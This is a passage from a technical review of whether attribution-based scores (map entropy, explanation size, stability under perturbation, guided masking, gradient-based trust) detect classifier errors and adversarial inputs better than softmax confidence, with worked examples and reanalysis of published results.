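There are two opposite hypotheses about how attribution entropy relates to errors. A classifier might err because it finds no clear evidence and relies on many weak clues. Wrong predictions would then have high entropy, and the detector should flag scattered maps. Alternatively, the classifier might err because it relies on one misleading detail, such as a dog's pointed, wolf-like ears. In that case, wrong predictions would have low entropy, and the detector should flag concentrated maps.

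The hypotheses also differ in how much entropy could add to confidence as an error score. Weak clues tend to produce a low softmax probability, so a scattered map would often flag errors that the low probability already flags. A misleading detail can produce a high probability. If these errors had unusually concentrated maps, entropy could detect some of the confident errors that softmax probability misses.

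If some errors have higher entropy than correct predictions and others have lower entropy, a single threshold can fail even though entropy is informative. Suppose all correct predictions have an entropy near 1.0, half of the errors have 1.3 and the other half have 0.7. Using high entropy as the error score ranks half of the errors above every correct prediction and half below, so its AUROC is 0.5. Flagging entropies far from 1.0 in either direction would catch every error.

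Published examples support both hypotheses. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), the Grad-CAM map highlights the tail of a tiger shark that the network mistakes for a hammerhead, but covers the whole body of a tiger shark that it classifies correctly. In *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026), some maps for misclassified photographs of diseased plants spread faintly over the whole leaf, while others concentrate on a spot that resembles the symptoms of another disease.

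Scattered maps can accompany low confidence. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) shows two scans in which the map covers visible tumours and the predicted probability is 0.8. In another scan, the map spreads across the abdomen and peaks outside the liver, and the predicted probability is 0.6. All of these observations come from individual examples, so they cannot show how often correct predictions have similar maps.

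The entropy of the classifier's output is a strong alternative to attribution scores. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (Sharma, 2026) computed it for brain scans with 20 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Excluding the most uncertain 5% of scans raised accuracy from 96% to 98%, so those scans contained about half of the errors. An attribution score that flagged mostly the same scans would add little.

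For tabular data, low attribution entropy may also be a sign of memorisation. *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) applies the entropy formula to SHAP values to describe a privacy attack. The attacker assumes that a model relies on only a few features for examples it has memorised, so low SHAP entropy suggests that a household's data were in the training set. Models usually classify memorised examples correctly, so if the assumption holds, low entropy would indicate correct predictions in the training data even if it indicated errors in new data. This is another reason to set the threshold on examples the model was not trained on.

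### Measured entropy on CT images

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have directly compared the entropy of Grad-CAM maps or SHAP values with softmax probability as an error detector. The closest measurement concerns uncertainty and comes from *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026), in which Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah trained a network to recognise 11 organs in CT images. They used conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of possible labels, designed here to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. An image gets several labels when its classification is uncertain.

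On 1,000 test images, Grad-CAM entropy tended to be lower for images with larger label sets (rank correlation −0.30), the opposite of what the scattered-evidence hypothesis predicts. Entropy averaged 15.37 bits for images with one label and 15.16 bits for those with several, equivalent to an even spread over 84% and 73% of the image. The maximum for a map of 224 by 224 pixels is 15.61 bits, so both groups have very diffuse maps.

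Octadion and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as a focus on ambiguous anatomy, such as the boundary between two organs. A simpler explanation is that some organs produce more concentrated maps than others and are also harder to classify. Only 71% of the images the network labelled as a left kidney were left kidneys, while its labels for the liver and left lung were almost always right. Comparing maps within each predicted organ would distinguish the two explanations.

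The label sets come from the softmax probabilities, so the correlation shows that entropy partly overlaps with confidence. Octadion and colleagues did not compare the entropy of correct and incorrect predictions, which is needed to calculate an error-detection AUROC or a gain over confidence.

### Maps that look alike for right and wrong answers

Both hypotheses assume that errors have unusual maps. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the location of the evidence was not unusual in errors. The classifiers in this study divide a microscope slide into thousands of patches and give each an attention weight, which determines how much the patch counts in the result. Attention weights are not strictly attributions, but people use them the same way.

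The attention weights ranked patches inside the relevant lesion above the rest of the slide with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84, and did so equally well for misclassified and correctly classified slides. The share of attention inside the lesion is therefore unlikely to help detect errors. A new error signal would have been valuable for atypical slides, where the classifiers' uncertainty did not identify the errors. The classifiers had more trouble classifying the lesion than locating it. When Hernandez and colleagues gave them only the patches inside the lesion, the classifiers got better at distinguishing benign from atypical tissue, but not at the three finer distinctions involving atypical lesions.

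Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether networks that attend to the right region perform better on new data. They built training sets with a misleading clue. In the first, the clue was the hospital: 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital, while most of those in the test set came from another. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the clue was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They then trained networks using several methods meant to make them ignore everything outside a region that matters for the diagnosis.

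The table gives each classifier's own AUROC on the test set and the overlap between the region and the pixels with the highest integrated gradients. An overlap of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
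| Penalty if scrambling changes the internal representation | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the region | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

For pneumonia, the network with the best AUROC had the smallest overlap. A network can therefore improve without its maps looking more sensible. However, this compares different networks, whereas a misclassification detector has to compare predictions of the same network.

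In an appendix that comes closer to that task, Viviano and colleagues averaged the maps of correct predictions and, separately, the maps of wrong ones. The two averages clearly differed on artificial images in which a box in one corner was the misleading clue, but showed no obvious difference on the X-rays. Averaging can hide a difference in entropy, though. If each error came from a detail in a different place, every error's map would be concentrated but their average would be diffuse.

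In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of wrong labels in the training data. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after swapping the labels of 10% of the training images. For each mislabelled image, they compared this network's attribution map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the attribution methods they tested, where 1 means identical.

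This is weaker evidence against error detection than it may seem, because a network can still classify a mislabelled bird correctly, and the two maps should then look alike. Attributions also succeeded in a related test. All the training birds appeared against sky and all the dogs against bamboo, so the network learned to rely on the background, and the maps showed this.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to judge whether various networks were good enough to sell, based on images, predictions and attribution maps. The participants rejected the network with mislabelled training data, but mainly because of its wrong predictions. They could tell a prediction was wrong because they recognised the animal, which an automatic detector cannot do.

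### The size of a guaranteed explanation

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did compare a one-number explanation score with confidence. Their explanation is a set $A$ of pixels that guarantees the prediction. As long as these pixels keep their values, no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each of the others can alter the predicted class:

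$$x'_i=x_i\ \text{for } i\in A,\quad |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for } i\notin A\quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat y(x')=\hat y(x)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. To find such a set, the program VeriX+ tries releasing pixels from it one group at a time. A verification tool checks whether any permitted change to the released pixels could alter the class, and if none could, the group stays released. The program stops when it cannot release any more pixels, and the number of remaining pixels is the explanation size. A different release order might have produced a smaller set.

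A large explanation means that small changes to relatively few pixels could alter the prediction, so size should be related to the margin. In a linear two-class model with weights $w_i$, changes to the released pixels can reduce the margin $m$ by at most $\varepsilon\sum_{i\notin A}|w_i|$. The guarantee therefore holds if

$$m>\varepsilon\sum_{i\notin A}|w_i|$$

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Each released pixel then uses up 0.005 of the margin. With a margin of 3, the program can release almost 600 pixels, which leaves an explanation of about 184 pixels. With a margin of 1, the explanation has about 584. In this model, the size of the explanation adds no information beyond the margin. In a nonlinear network, the effect of a pixel varies from image to image, so the size could add some.

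Wu and colleagues found that, for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, attributions averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. But for digits altered by an adversarial attack, the average was 466 pixels even when the network classified them correctly. A threshold chosen on ordinary digits would therefore probably flag many correct predictions on altered digits as errors.

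To test error detection, they took 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions for each of two datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They measured the AUROC of explanation size and of maximum confidence separately, and describe size as competitive on both datasets. They make a stronger claim about detecting images from another dataset, where size had a higher AUROC than confidence.

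They also combined the two scores in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a prediction right or wrong according to the most similar examples. They trained it on 700 of the 1,000 predictions, and it was correct on 82% of the remaining 300 for digits and 73% for traffic signs. Guessing would achieve about 50%. Wu and colleagues do not report how accurate the same classifier is with confidence alone, so the gain over confidence is unknown. With 300 test cases, each accuracy is uncertain by four or five percentage points, so a small gain would have been hard to detect.

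In use, errors would be much rarer, since the digit network is wrong only about 6% of the time. If the detector caught 82% of the network's errors and wrongly flagged 18% of its correct predictions, only about 23% of the flagged predictions would be real errors.

Computing the explanations is also slow. The fastest version took 28 seconds per digit for a network with two hidden layers of ten units each, and about four minutes per traffic sign for a small convolutional network.

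## Instability under perturbation as an error score

Entropy and explanation size describe the attributions of a single, unaltered input. Other scores measure what changes when the input is altered slightly. Attribution instability measures how much the attributions change. Guided masking uses the attributions to choose which features to blank out, then checks whether the prediction stays the same. Researchers using either method hope that wrong predictions are more fragile than correct ones. But predictions with a small margin are also fragile, and a confidence baseline already flags those.

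### Measuring attribution instability

A detector based on attribution instability takes five steps.

1. Compute the attributions for the predicted class.
2. Make several slightly altered copies of the input, for instance with added noise or a small rotation.
3. Compute the attributions for each copy, still for the class predicted on the original.
4. Measure how similar each copy's attributions are to the original ones, and average the results.
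5. Flag the prediction if the average similarity falls below a threshold.

After rotating an image, one also has to rotate the map back before comparing it. It is hard to know in advance which alterations are small. On CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found that JPEG compression changed pixel values about half as much as a 10% brightness increase did, yet it changed 22% of predictions, compared with 3% for the brightness increase. A two-degree rotation left every one of their tiny retinal scans unchanged.

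Two common measures of similarity use only the order of the features. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $d_i$ is the change in feature $i$'s rank, and the formula assumes no ties. The top-$k$ overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of features in both top-$k$ lists divided by the number in at least one. In the table, the original attributions are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

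| Attributions of the altered copy | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top two | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.50, 0.15, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |

A different copy is the least stable under each measure. On a photograph, the rank correlation also depends heavily on thousands of unimportant pixels, whose order can change without consequence.

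Other measures scale the change in the attributions. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes dividing it by the change in the model's behaviour. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists versions that divide it by the change in the input, the internal representation or the logits. Researchers designed these measures to judge explanation methods, but dividing by the change in the logits could also help a detector, because it lowers the scores of inputs whose logits change a lot.

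### Instability from a small margin

Suppose a detector skips the precaution in step 3 and explains whichever class the classifier predicts for each copy. In a linear two-class model, a changed prediction reverses the sign of every attribution, so the rank correlation drops from 1 to −1. The instability score then mostly counts changed predictions. Kalita and Singh prove that an alteration can change the prediction only if

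$$m\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

where $m$ is the margin between the top two logits and $\Delta$ is the list of changes in the logits. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the margin is 2, so $\Delta$ must have a length of at least 1.41. A fall of 1 in the top logit and a rise of 1 in the next is just enough to produce a tie.

Instability can still depend on the margin even when the same class is explained before and after perturbation. For example, suppose a model has one feature, its score and attribution both equal $x$, and its decision threshold is zero. If noise shifts $x$ by 0.1 on average, the attribution changes by 50% at $x=0.2$ and by 5% at $x=2$. A measure of relative change would therefore rank these predictions the same way the margin does.

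Attribution instability can improve a detector that already uses confidence only if, among predictions with the same logits, the attributions of wrong predictions change more (or less) than those of right ones. Kalita and Singh tested the equivalent condition for outputs, starting with a logistic model that used the softmax probability and the margin. Adding the share of perturbed copies that kept their predicted class changed the AUROC by 0.001. Also adding the average change in confidence left the AUROC 0.001 below that of the original model. The same test would work for attribution similarity.

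### Instability from random sampling

LIME and KernelSHAP draw masks at random, and SHAP often uses a random sample of background data, so their attributions can change even when the input does not. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeatedly explained the same predictions of the same models, each time with a new sample of 100 background examples. For one loan applicant whom a model rejected with high confidence, two runs shared none of their top three features.

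Hwang and colleagues also compared this randomness with the effect of retraining the model. Retraining generally mattered more on the smaller datasets, and the choice of background sample mattered more on the larger ones. High confidence did not guarantee a stable explanation. This does not establish that instability adds information about errors that confidence lacks, because instability caused by sampling may be unrelated to whether the prediction is right.

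To separate the effect of the perturbation from the explainer's own randomness, one can rerun the explainer on the unaltered input and measure how much the attributions vary. Using the same masks and background data for the original and its perturbed copies also removes much of the noise. TreeSHAP does not use random masks. Summarising the background data with a few typical examples makes repeated runs agree better, but Hwang and colleagues found that the resulting attributions can differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

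### A stability score for business data

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a stability score for tables, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). It compares the SHAP values $\phi_j(x)$ of an input with those of $K=20$ noisy copies $x'_k$:

$$\mathrm{CIES}(x)=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\frac1K\sum_k\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right),\qquad w_j=\frac{1/r_j}{\sum_i 1/r_i}$$

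The rank $r_j$ is 1 for the feature with the largest attribution, 2 for the next and so on, so changes in the largest attributions count most. Suppose an input has SHAP values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and the denominator is 4.7/11. If every noisy copy has SHAP values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the numerator is 0.9/11 and CIES is 1 − 0.9/4.7, or 0.81.

The noise has a standard deviation of 3% of each feature's value. In a linear model whose features are standardised to have a mean of zero, each SHAP value is proportional to its feature, so the noise changes every SHAP value by about 2.4% on average. CIES would then be about 0.976 for every input, so it can distinguish right predictions from wrong ones only where the model is nonlinear.

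Văduva and colleagues tested CIES on data about customers who might cancel a phone contract, loan applicants, and employees who might resign. They used four kinds of tree ensemble, with and without synthetic examples to balance the classes. They compared CIES only with each model's overall F1 score (a summary of precision and recall) and found no systematic relationship. They did not test whether CIES was lower for wrong predictions than for right ones.

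Stable explanations can accompany poor predictions. One of their random forests, which predicted resignations, had an average CIES of 0.94 but an F1 score of only 0.17. Its accuracy of 84% was no better than predicting that everyone would stay. When it was trained with synthetic examples, its F1 score rose to 0.33 and its CIES fell to 0.77.

This comparison between models does not rule out using CIES to detect a single model's errors. The data for a proper test already exist. Văduva and colleagues computed CIES for 100 predictions in each of 24 configurations, and at the accuracies they report, about 450 of these 2,400 predictions should be wrong.

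CIES overlaps with the stability of the predicted probability under the same noise but does not duplicate it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for random forests and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the other three kinds of model. The part of CIES that differs could still be irrelevant to errors. Replacing SHAP with LIME lowered CIES in every configuration tested, in one case from 0.94 to 0.52 for the same type of model and data, which is consistent with LIME's greater randomness.

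### Masking features in order of attribution

Guided masking began as a way to detect adversarial inputs. In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha et al. (2019) compute integrated gradients and progressively black out the pixels with positive attributions, starting with the highest. The score is the share of these pixels masked when the predicted class first changes. A low score suggests that the prediction depends on a few pixels.

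On ordinary handwritten digits, masking the top 10% of pixels changed 6% of predictions, and masking the top 20% changed 19%. On adversarial digits, masking the top 20% changed 53% to 72% of predictions, depending on the attack. A detector that flagged every changed prediction at the 20% level would therefore catch most adversarial digits but also flag 19% of ordinary ones. On ImageNet photographs, masking the top 0.4% of pixels would catch 71% to 97% of adversarial images but flag 33% of ordinary ones.

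Jha and colleagues did not separate the ordinary images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong, so these figures are weak evidence about natural errors. Some of the 19% of ordinary images whose predictions changed may have been misclassified, but digit classifiers make so few errors that most of them must have been classified correctly.

### The attribution-based confidence metric

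Later in 2019, the same group replaced the fixed order with random sampling. The attribution-based confidence metric of Jha and colleagues works as follows.

1. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of every feature, with zero as the reference value.
2. Record the predicted class.
3. Turn the attributions into sampling probabilities:

$$P_j=\frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k|A_k/x_k|}$$

4. Make $S$ copies of the input, resetting feature $j$ to its reference value with probability $P_j$.
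5. Run the classifier on the copies.
6. Report the share of copies that keep the predicted class as the confidence.

In step 3, Jha and colleagues divide a feature's integrated gradient by the feature's value. This gives the average gradient along the path, which they use to estimate how sensitive the output is to that feature.

For example, a two-class model might predict "yes" when its score is above zero. The score is −5 at the reference input and 3 at the actual input, so the attributions add up to 8. Each copy resets exactly one feature.

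| Feature | Value | Attribution | Attribution ÷ value | Sampling probability | Score after reset | Prediction holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | Yes |

Only resetting feature 1 changes the prediction, and half of the copies reset it, so the confidence is about 0.5. Another input to the same linear model has values 1, 2, 4 and 4. Every attribution is 2, and the score is again 3. Resetting any one feature leaves a score of 1, which doesn't change the prediction, so the confidence is 1.

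The two inputs have the same margin, so the metric contains information that the margin lacks. In this linear model, a copy changes class only if the attribution of the reset feature exceeds the margin. The metric therefore combines the margin with how concentrated the attributions are. Whether that helps depends on whether errors tend to rest on a few features.

The example also shows a weakness in the sampling rule. Resetting feature 4 lowers the score twice as much as resetting feature 2, but the rule selects feature 4 half as often. This happens because the rule measures the effect of a small change, while the test resets the feature completely.

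The published steps leave two details open for images. A black pixel's value and attribution are both zero, so their ratio is undefined. Because the probabilities add up to one, the steps reset only one feature per copy on average. Resetting a single pixel rarely changes how a network classifies a digit, so the reported scores probably depend on masking more pixels than that.

Jha and colleagues applied the metric to a network trained on MNIST digits. They compared ordinary digits with images from FashionMNIST (clothes) and notMNIST (letters), which the network can only misclassify as digits.

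| Images | Share with confidence above 0.85 |
|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 70% |
| FashionMNIST clothes | 19% |
| notMNIST letters | 26% |

A threshold of 0.85 would reject most of the foreign images, but also 30% of the digits. Networks usually classify about 99% of these digits correctly, so nearly all the rejected digits would be false alarms. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, separated the foreign images slightly better than integrated gradients, which did better than plain gradients.

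The study compares the metric with an output-based confidence score only once. Jha and colleagues rotated digits by 50 degrees, which lowers the network's accuracy, and plotted the distributions of the new metric and of confidence scores from a calibrated scaling model, which adjusts softmax probabilities to match observed accuracy. The plot can show which method's confidence drops more on difficult data, but not whether either method gives misclassified digits lower scores than correctly classified ones. The study does not compare the metric with softmax probability on ordinary errors, so it is unknown whether the metric detects them better. The study also lacks a control that masks random pixels, which would show whether the attributions contribute anything.

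*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses the reverse test. It starts with an image that shows only the features the attribution selects, adds a few more, and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

### Variation across classes

*VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) uses a third source of variation, keeping the image the same and varying the class in the explanation. For a predicted class P, it makes a map of why the model predicted P and not Q, for each class Q with a softmax probability above 0.00001. The variance of each pixel across these maps forms a new map of where the explanations differ.

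They summarise this variance map by its overlap with the ordinary attribution map and by its mean divided by its standard deviation, which is higher when the variance spreads more evenly over the image. They computed both measures for 500 ImageNet photographs across six networks and four attribution methods. The table shows the averages for Grad-CAM on three of the networks.

| Network | Overlap, correct | Overlap, wrong | Mean ÷ deviation, correct | Mean ÷ deviation, wrong |
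|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 1.74 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

The mean divided by the deviation was higher for wrong predictions in all 24 combinations of network and method. Overlap was also higher for wrong predictions on every convolutional network, but on the Swin Transformer it was lower for two of the four methods. For one of these two methods, the difference reversed when Prabhushankar and AlRegib raised the cut-off for counting a pixel as highlighted.

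Such consistent differences suggest that these numbers contain evidence of error. But averages alone are not enough to calculate an error-detection AUROC, and the study does not compare them with the softmax probability. Confidence also affects the calculation directly, because when a network is nearly certain, few classes pass the 0.00001 cut-off and the variance is calculated from fewer maps. The number of classes that pass would be a simple confidence baseline for evaluating VOICE.

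The same researchers did compare another method with confidence. They introduced GradTrust in *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (2024). It asks how the weights of the network's last layer would have to change to favour other classes. The method sets a target $t_c$ of 1 for the ten likeliest classes other than the predicted one and 0 for all the rest. It then computes the gradient of the squared difference between the logits and these targets. For the weights $w_c$ of class $c$, the gradient is

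$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_c}\propto(z_c-t_c)\,h$$

where $J$ is the squared difference and $h$ is the list of activations that enter the last layer. GradTrust takes the variance of each class's gradient and divides the largest by the average of the others. But $h$ is the same for every class, so it cancels:

$$\text{GradTrust}=\frac{\max_c\,(z_c-t_c)^2}{\text{average of }(z_c-t_c)^2\text{ over the other likely classes}}$$

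(Squaring the gradients before taking the variance changes the powers to four, but $h$ still cancels.) GradTrust is therefore a function of the logits alone, so it belongs with the confidence baselines and contains no information about which parts of the image mattered.

If only three other classes are likely, logits of 10, 6, 5 and 4 give a GradTrust of 6.0, which is 100 divided by the average of 25, 16 and 9. Raising the second logit to 9 lowers GradTrust to 3.4, much as it would lower a margin. Unlike the softmax probability, GradTrust also depends on the overall level of the logits, so adding 5 to each of the original four lowers it from 6.0 to 2.8.

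Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested GradTrust on 14 networks with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They ranked the images by each score, plotted accuracy against the percentile of the score and measured the area under the curve. The table shows the areas for six of the networks, in per cent.

| Network | Softmax probability | Negative log-likelihood | Margin | GradTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
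| AlexNet | 72.9 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 92.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 85.7 | 92.2 |
| EfficientNet-v2 | 91.5 | 71.4 | 85.1 | 93.6 |
| ConvNeXt-t | 88.2 | 79.2 | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| ViT-b-16 | 86.0 | 82.9 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| MaxViT-t | 84.1 | 80.6 | 85.8 | 90.2 |

GradTrust beat the softmax probability on all 14 networks, but the margin beat GradTrust on five of them, mostly newer and more accurate ones. GradTrust also beat the softmax probability on all five networks that recognise actions in videos, but the margin beat GradTrust on the two transformers.

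Some of these areas are hard to reconcile with a measure that depends only on the order of the images. AlexNet classifies about 57% of the validation images correctly. If the curve shows accuracy among the most trusted 1%, 2% and so on, a perfect ranking would have an area of only 89%, below GradTrust's 92.1%. The negative log-likelihood of the predicted class equals $-\ln p$, which contains the same ranking as the softmax probability $p$, yet the two areas differ by 10 points for AlexNet and 20 for EfficientNet-v2. The measure may depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. GradTrust's lead over softmax probability therefore needs confirming with an error-detection AUROC.

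### Computing cost

Perturbation methods require many runs of the classifier, so a fair comparison would allow a confidence baseline the same number of runs. The table gives rough estimates of the computation needed for one prediction, based on six altered copies, 50 steps for integrated gradients, 100 masked copies for the attribution-based confidence metric, and a backward pass that takes as much computation as a forward pass.

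| Method | Equivalent runs of the classifier |
|---|---|
| Softmax probability, margin or GradTrust | 1 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 |
| Average probability over the altered copies | 7 |
| Instability of gradients | 14 |
| Attribution-based confidence | 201 |
| Instability of integrated gradients | 700 |
| Instability of KernelSHAP | 716,800 |

The last row uses the settings of Hwang and colleagues for a table with ten columns, where each explanation fills in 1,024 combinations of features from 100 background examples. Explaining 9,000 predictions this way took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, or 9.6 seconds per prediction. CIES also requires explaining 20 noisy copies, which would take more than three minutes per prediction. With TreeSHAP, CIES takes at most a tenth of a second, so computing time is a much smaller obstacle for tree models.

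An ensemble also requires training several networks, and versions that need less computation may improve little on a single network. Kalita and Singh trained five last layers on top of one shared network, which adds almost no computation to a run. The ensemble's softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single last layer. The ensemble's probability still beat their consistency score in all 36 runs.

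A detector's performance also depends on how it uses its extra runs. On the 13 networks where averaging the probabilities over altered copies only matched a single run, Kalita and Singh found that counting how often the predicted classes agreed did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.742. Counting discards the probabilities, and the attribution-based confidence metric also discards them when it counts agreement among its masked copies. Averaging the softmax probability of the original class over those copies would take no extra runs and might detect errors better.

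Measuring how unstable the gradients are also produces the classifier's outputs on the altered copies of the input. The confidence baseline should include those outputs, as Chapagai and colleagues' baseline does with mirrored X-rays, so that any gain over the baseline comes from the attributions.

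## Detecting adversarial inputs from their attributions

Attribution-based detectors score highest on adversarial inputs, where several studies report AUROCs or accuracies above 99%. These tests measure how well a detector separates altered inputs from unaltered ones, and the AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random altered input as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. Finding a classifier's ordinary errors is a different task, and a detector that is good at one may be poor at the other.

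### Manufactured mistakes

Ordinary errors happen because the input is hard for the classifier, whereas adversarial errors happen because someone has changed an input, often an easy one, until the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers can make any number of adversarial errors, so they can train their detectors on thousands, while Gogulapati's detector had 76 errors to learn from. Test sets usually contain about as many adversarial inputs as unaltered ones.

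This balance inflates precision. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that correctly classifies 99.8% of both adversarial and unaltered images raises about two false alarms for every attack it catches.

The alteration can also leave traces in the image itself, which a detector can learn to recognise without any evidence about the classifier. The detector in *FeatureLens* (2025) relies mainly on the image's frequency and gradient features, and uses SHAP only to explain its own decisions. A detector that relies on such traces may flag an altered image that the classifier still gets right, and may miss ordinary errors, which don't have these traces.

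Most tests can't reveal this problem because they leave out ordinary errors. Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on adversarial images made from correctly classified ones and used the originals for comparison. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) tested a detector on 9,339 unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. Their classifier got exactly that many of the 10,000 test images right (93.39%), which suggests that they dropped the misclassified ones.

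### Early detectors

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, trained a network to recognise adversarial images from their saliency maps. Each map is a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1, and $\Phi(x,m)$ is the image after blurring the areas where the mask is low. An optimisation procedure looks for a mask that lowers the class score $f$ while blurring as little as possible:

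$$\min_m\ f\big(\Phi(x,m)\big)+\lambda_1\sum_u(1-m_u)+\lambda_2R(m)$$

$R$ penalises jagged masks, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. One mask takes 300 optimisation steps.

Adversarial images produced visibly abnormal masks. After training on the masks of 4,000 images, the network distinguished clean from adversarial images with 93.6% accuracy on another 1,000, much better than with other kinds of saliency map. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred the areas that the masks highlighted in 5,000 adversarial images, the classifier returned to its original prediction for 41% of them. The test used one attack at one strength.

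Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, gave their detector both the image and its gradient map, stacked like extra colour channels. It correctly labelled at least 99% of handwritten digits as clean or adversarial, along with 91% to 98% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 84% to 94% of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. A simpler detector, given only the feature maps of the classifier's first layer, had already reached about 99% in a preliminary test, so these results don't show that saliency improves detection of the attacks tested. The researchers added saliency to make the detector harder to fool.

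Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built AmI, a detector of adversarial inputs to face recognition models. AmI identifies neurons that respond to parts of the face and checks whether the prediction depends on them. It does not compute attributions for individual pixels.

1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and list the neurons whose activity changes by more than the median for their layer.
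2. Copy the original nose onto other faces, and list the neurons whose activity changes by no more than the median.
3. Keep the neurons that appear on both lists for most of ten photographs. Do the same for the mouth and each eye.
4. Make a copy of the network that strengthens these neurons and weakens the others.
5. Flag a photograph if the two networks name different people.

Tao and colleagues report that AmI detected 94% of adversarial images on average across seven attacks and flagged 9.91% of unaltered ones. They compared AmI only with feature squeezing, which checks whether the prediction stays the same when the image is simplified, for example by reducing the number of colours. Feature squeezing detected 55% of adversarial images and flagged 23.3% of unaltered ones.

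Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, could not reproduce these detection rates with AmI's default settings. In six tests, AmI caught between 19% and 66% of adversarial images, where Tao and colleagues had reported 85% to 98%. The difference came from a constant $\beta$ in the formula that strengthens a neuron with activity $v$:

$$v'=v\left(1.15+1-e^{-(v-v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\right)$$

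Here $v_{\min}$ is the lowest activity and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For a neuron three standard deviations above the minimum, the default $\beta=60$ multiplies the activity by 1.20, and $\beta=8$ multiplies it by 1.46. A smaller $\beta$ changes the network more, so the two networks' predictions differ more often. Ma and Ye matched the published rates by tuning $\beta$ to each kind of attack, with values from 8 to 19, which a user can't do without knowing which attack to expect.

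Another of their experiments shows that such tuning can produce many false alarms. They altered 6,705 photographs with the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, but the classifier still recognised 5,385 of the faces correctly. With $\beta=5$, AmI flagged all 1,320 misclassified photographs, but this perfect detection rate means little because AmI also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the correctly classified ones.

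### How ML-LOO works

ML-LOO sets one colour value of one pixel at a time to zero and records the drop in the softmax probability as that value's attribution. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, so the detector has to run the classifier 3,073 times. The simplest version computes the interquartile range of the 3,072 attributions and flags the image if the range exceeds a threshold, since adversarial images tend to have a wider range. The standard deviation and the median absolute deviation worked almost as well.

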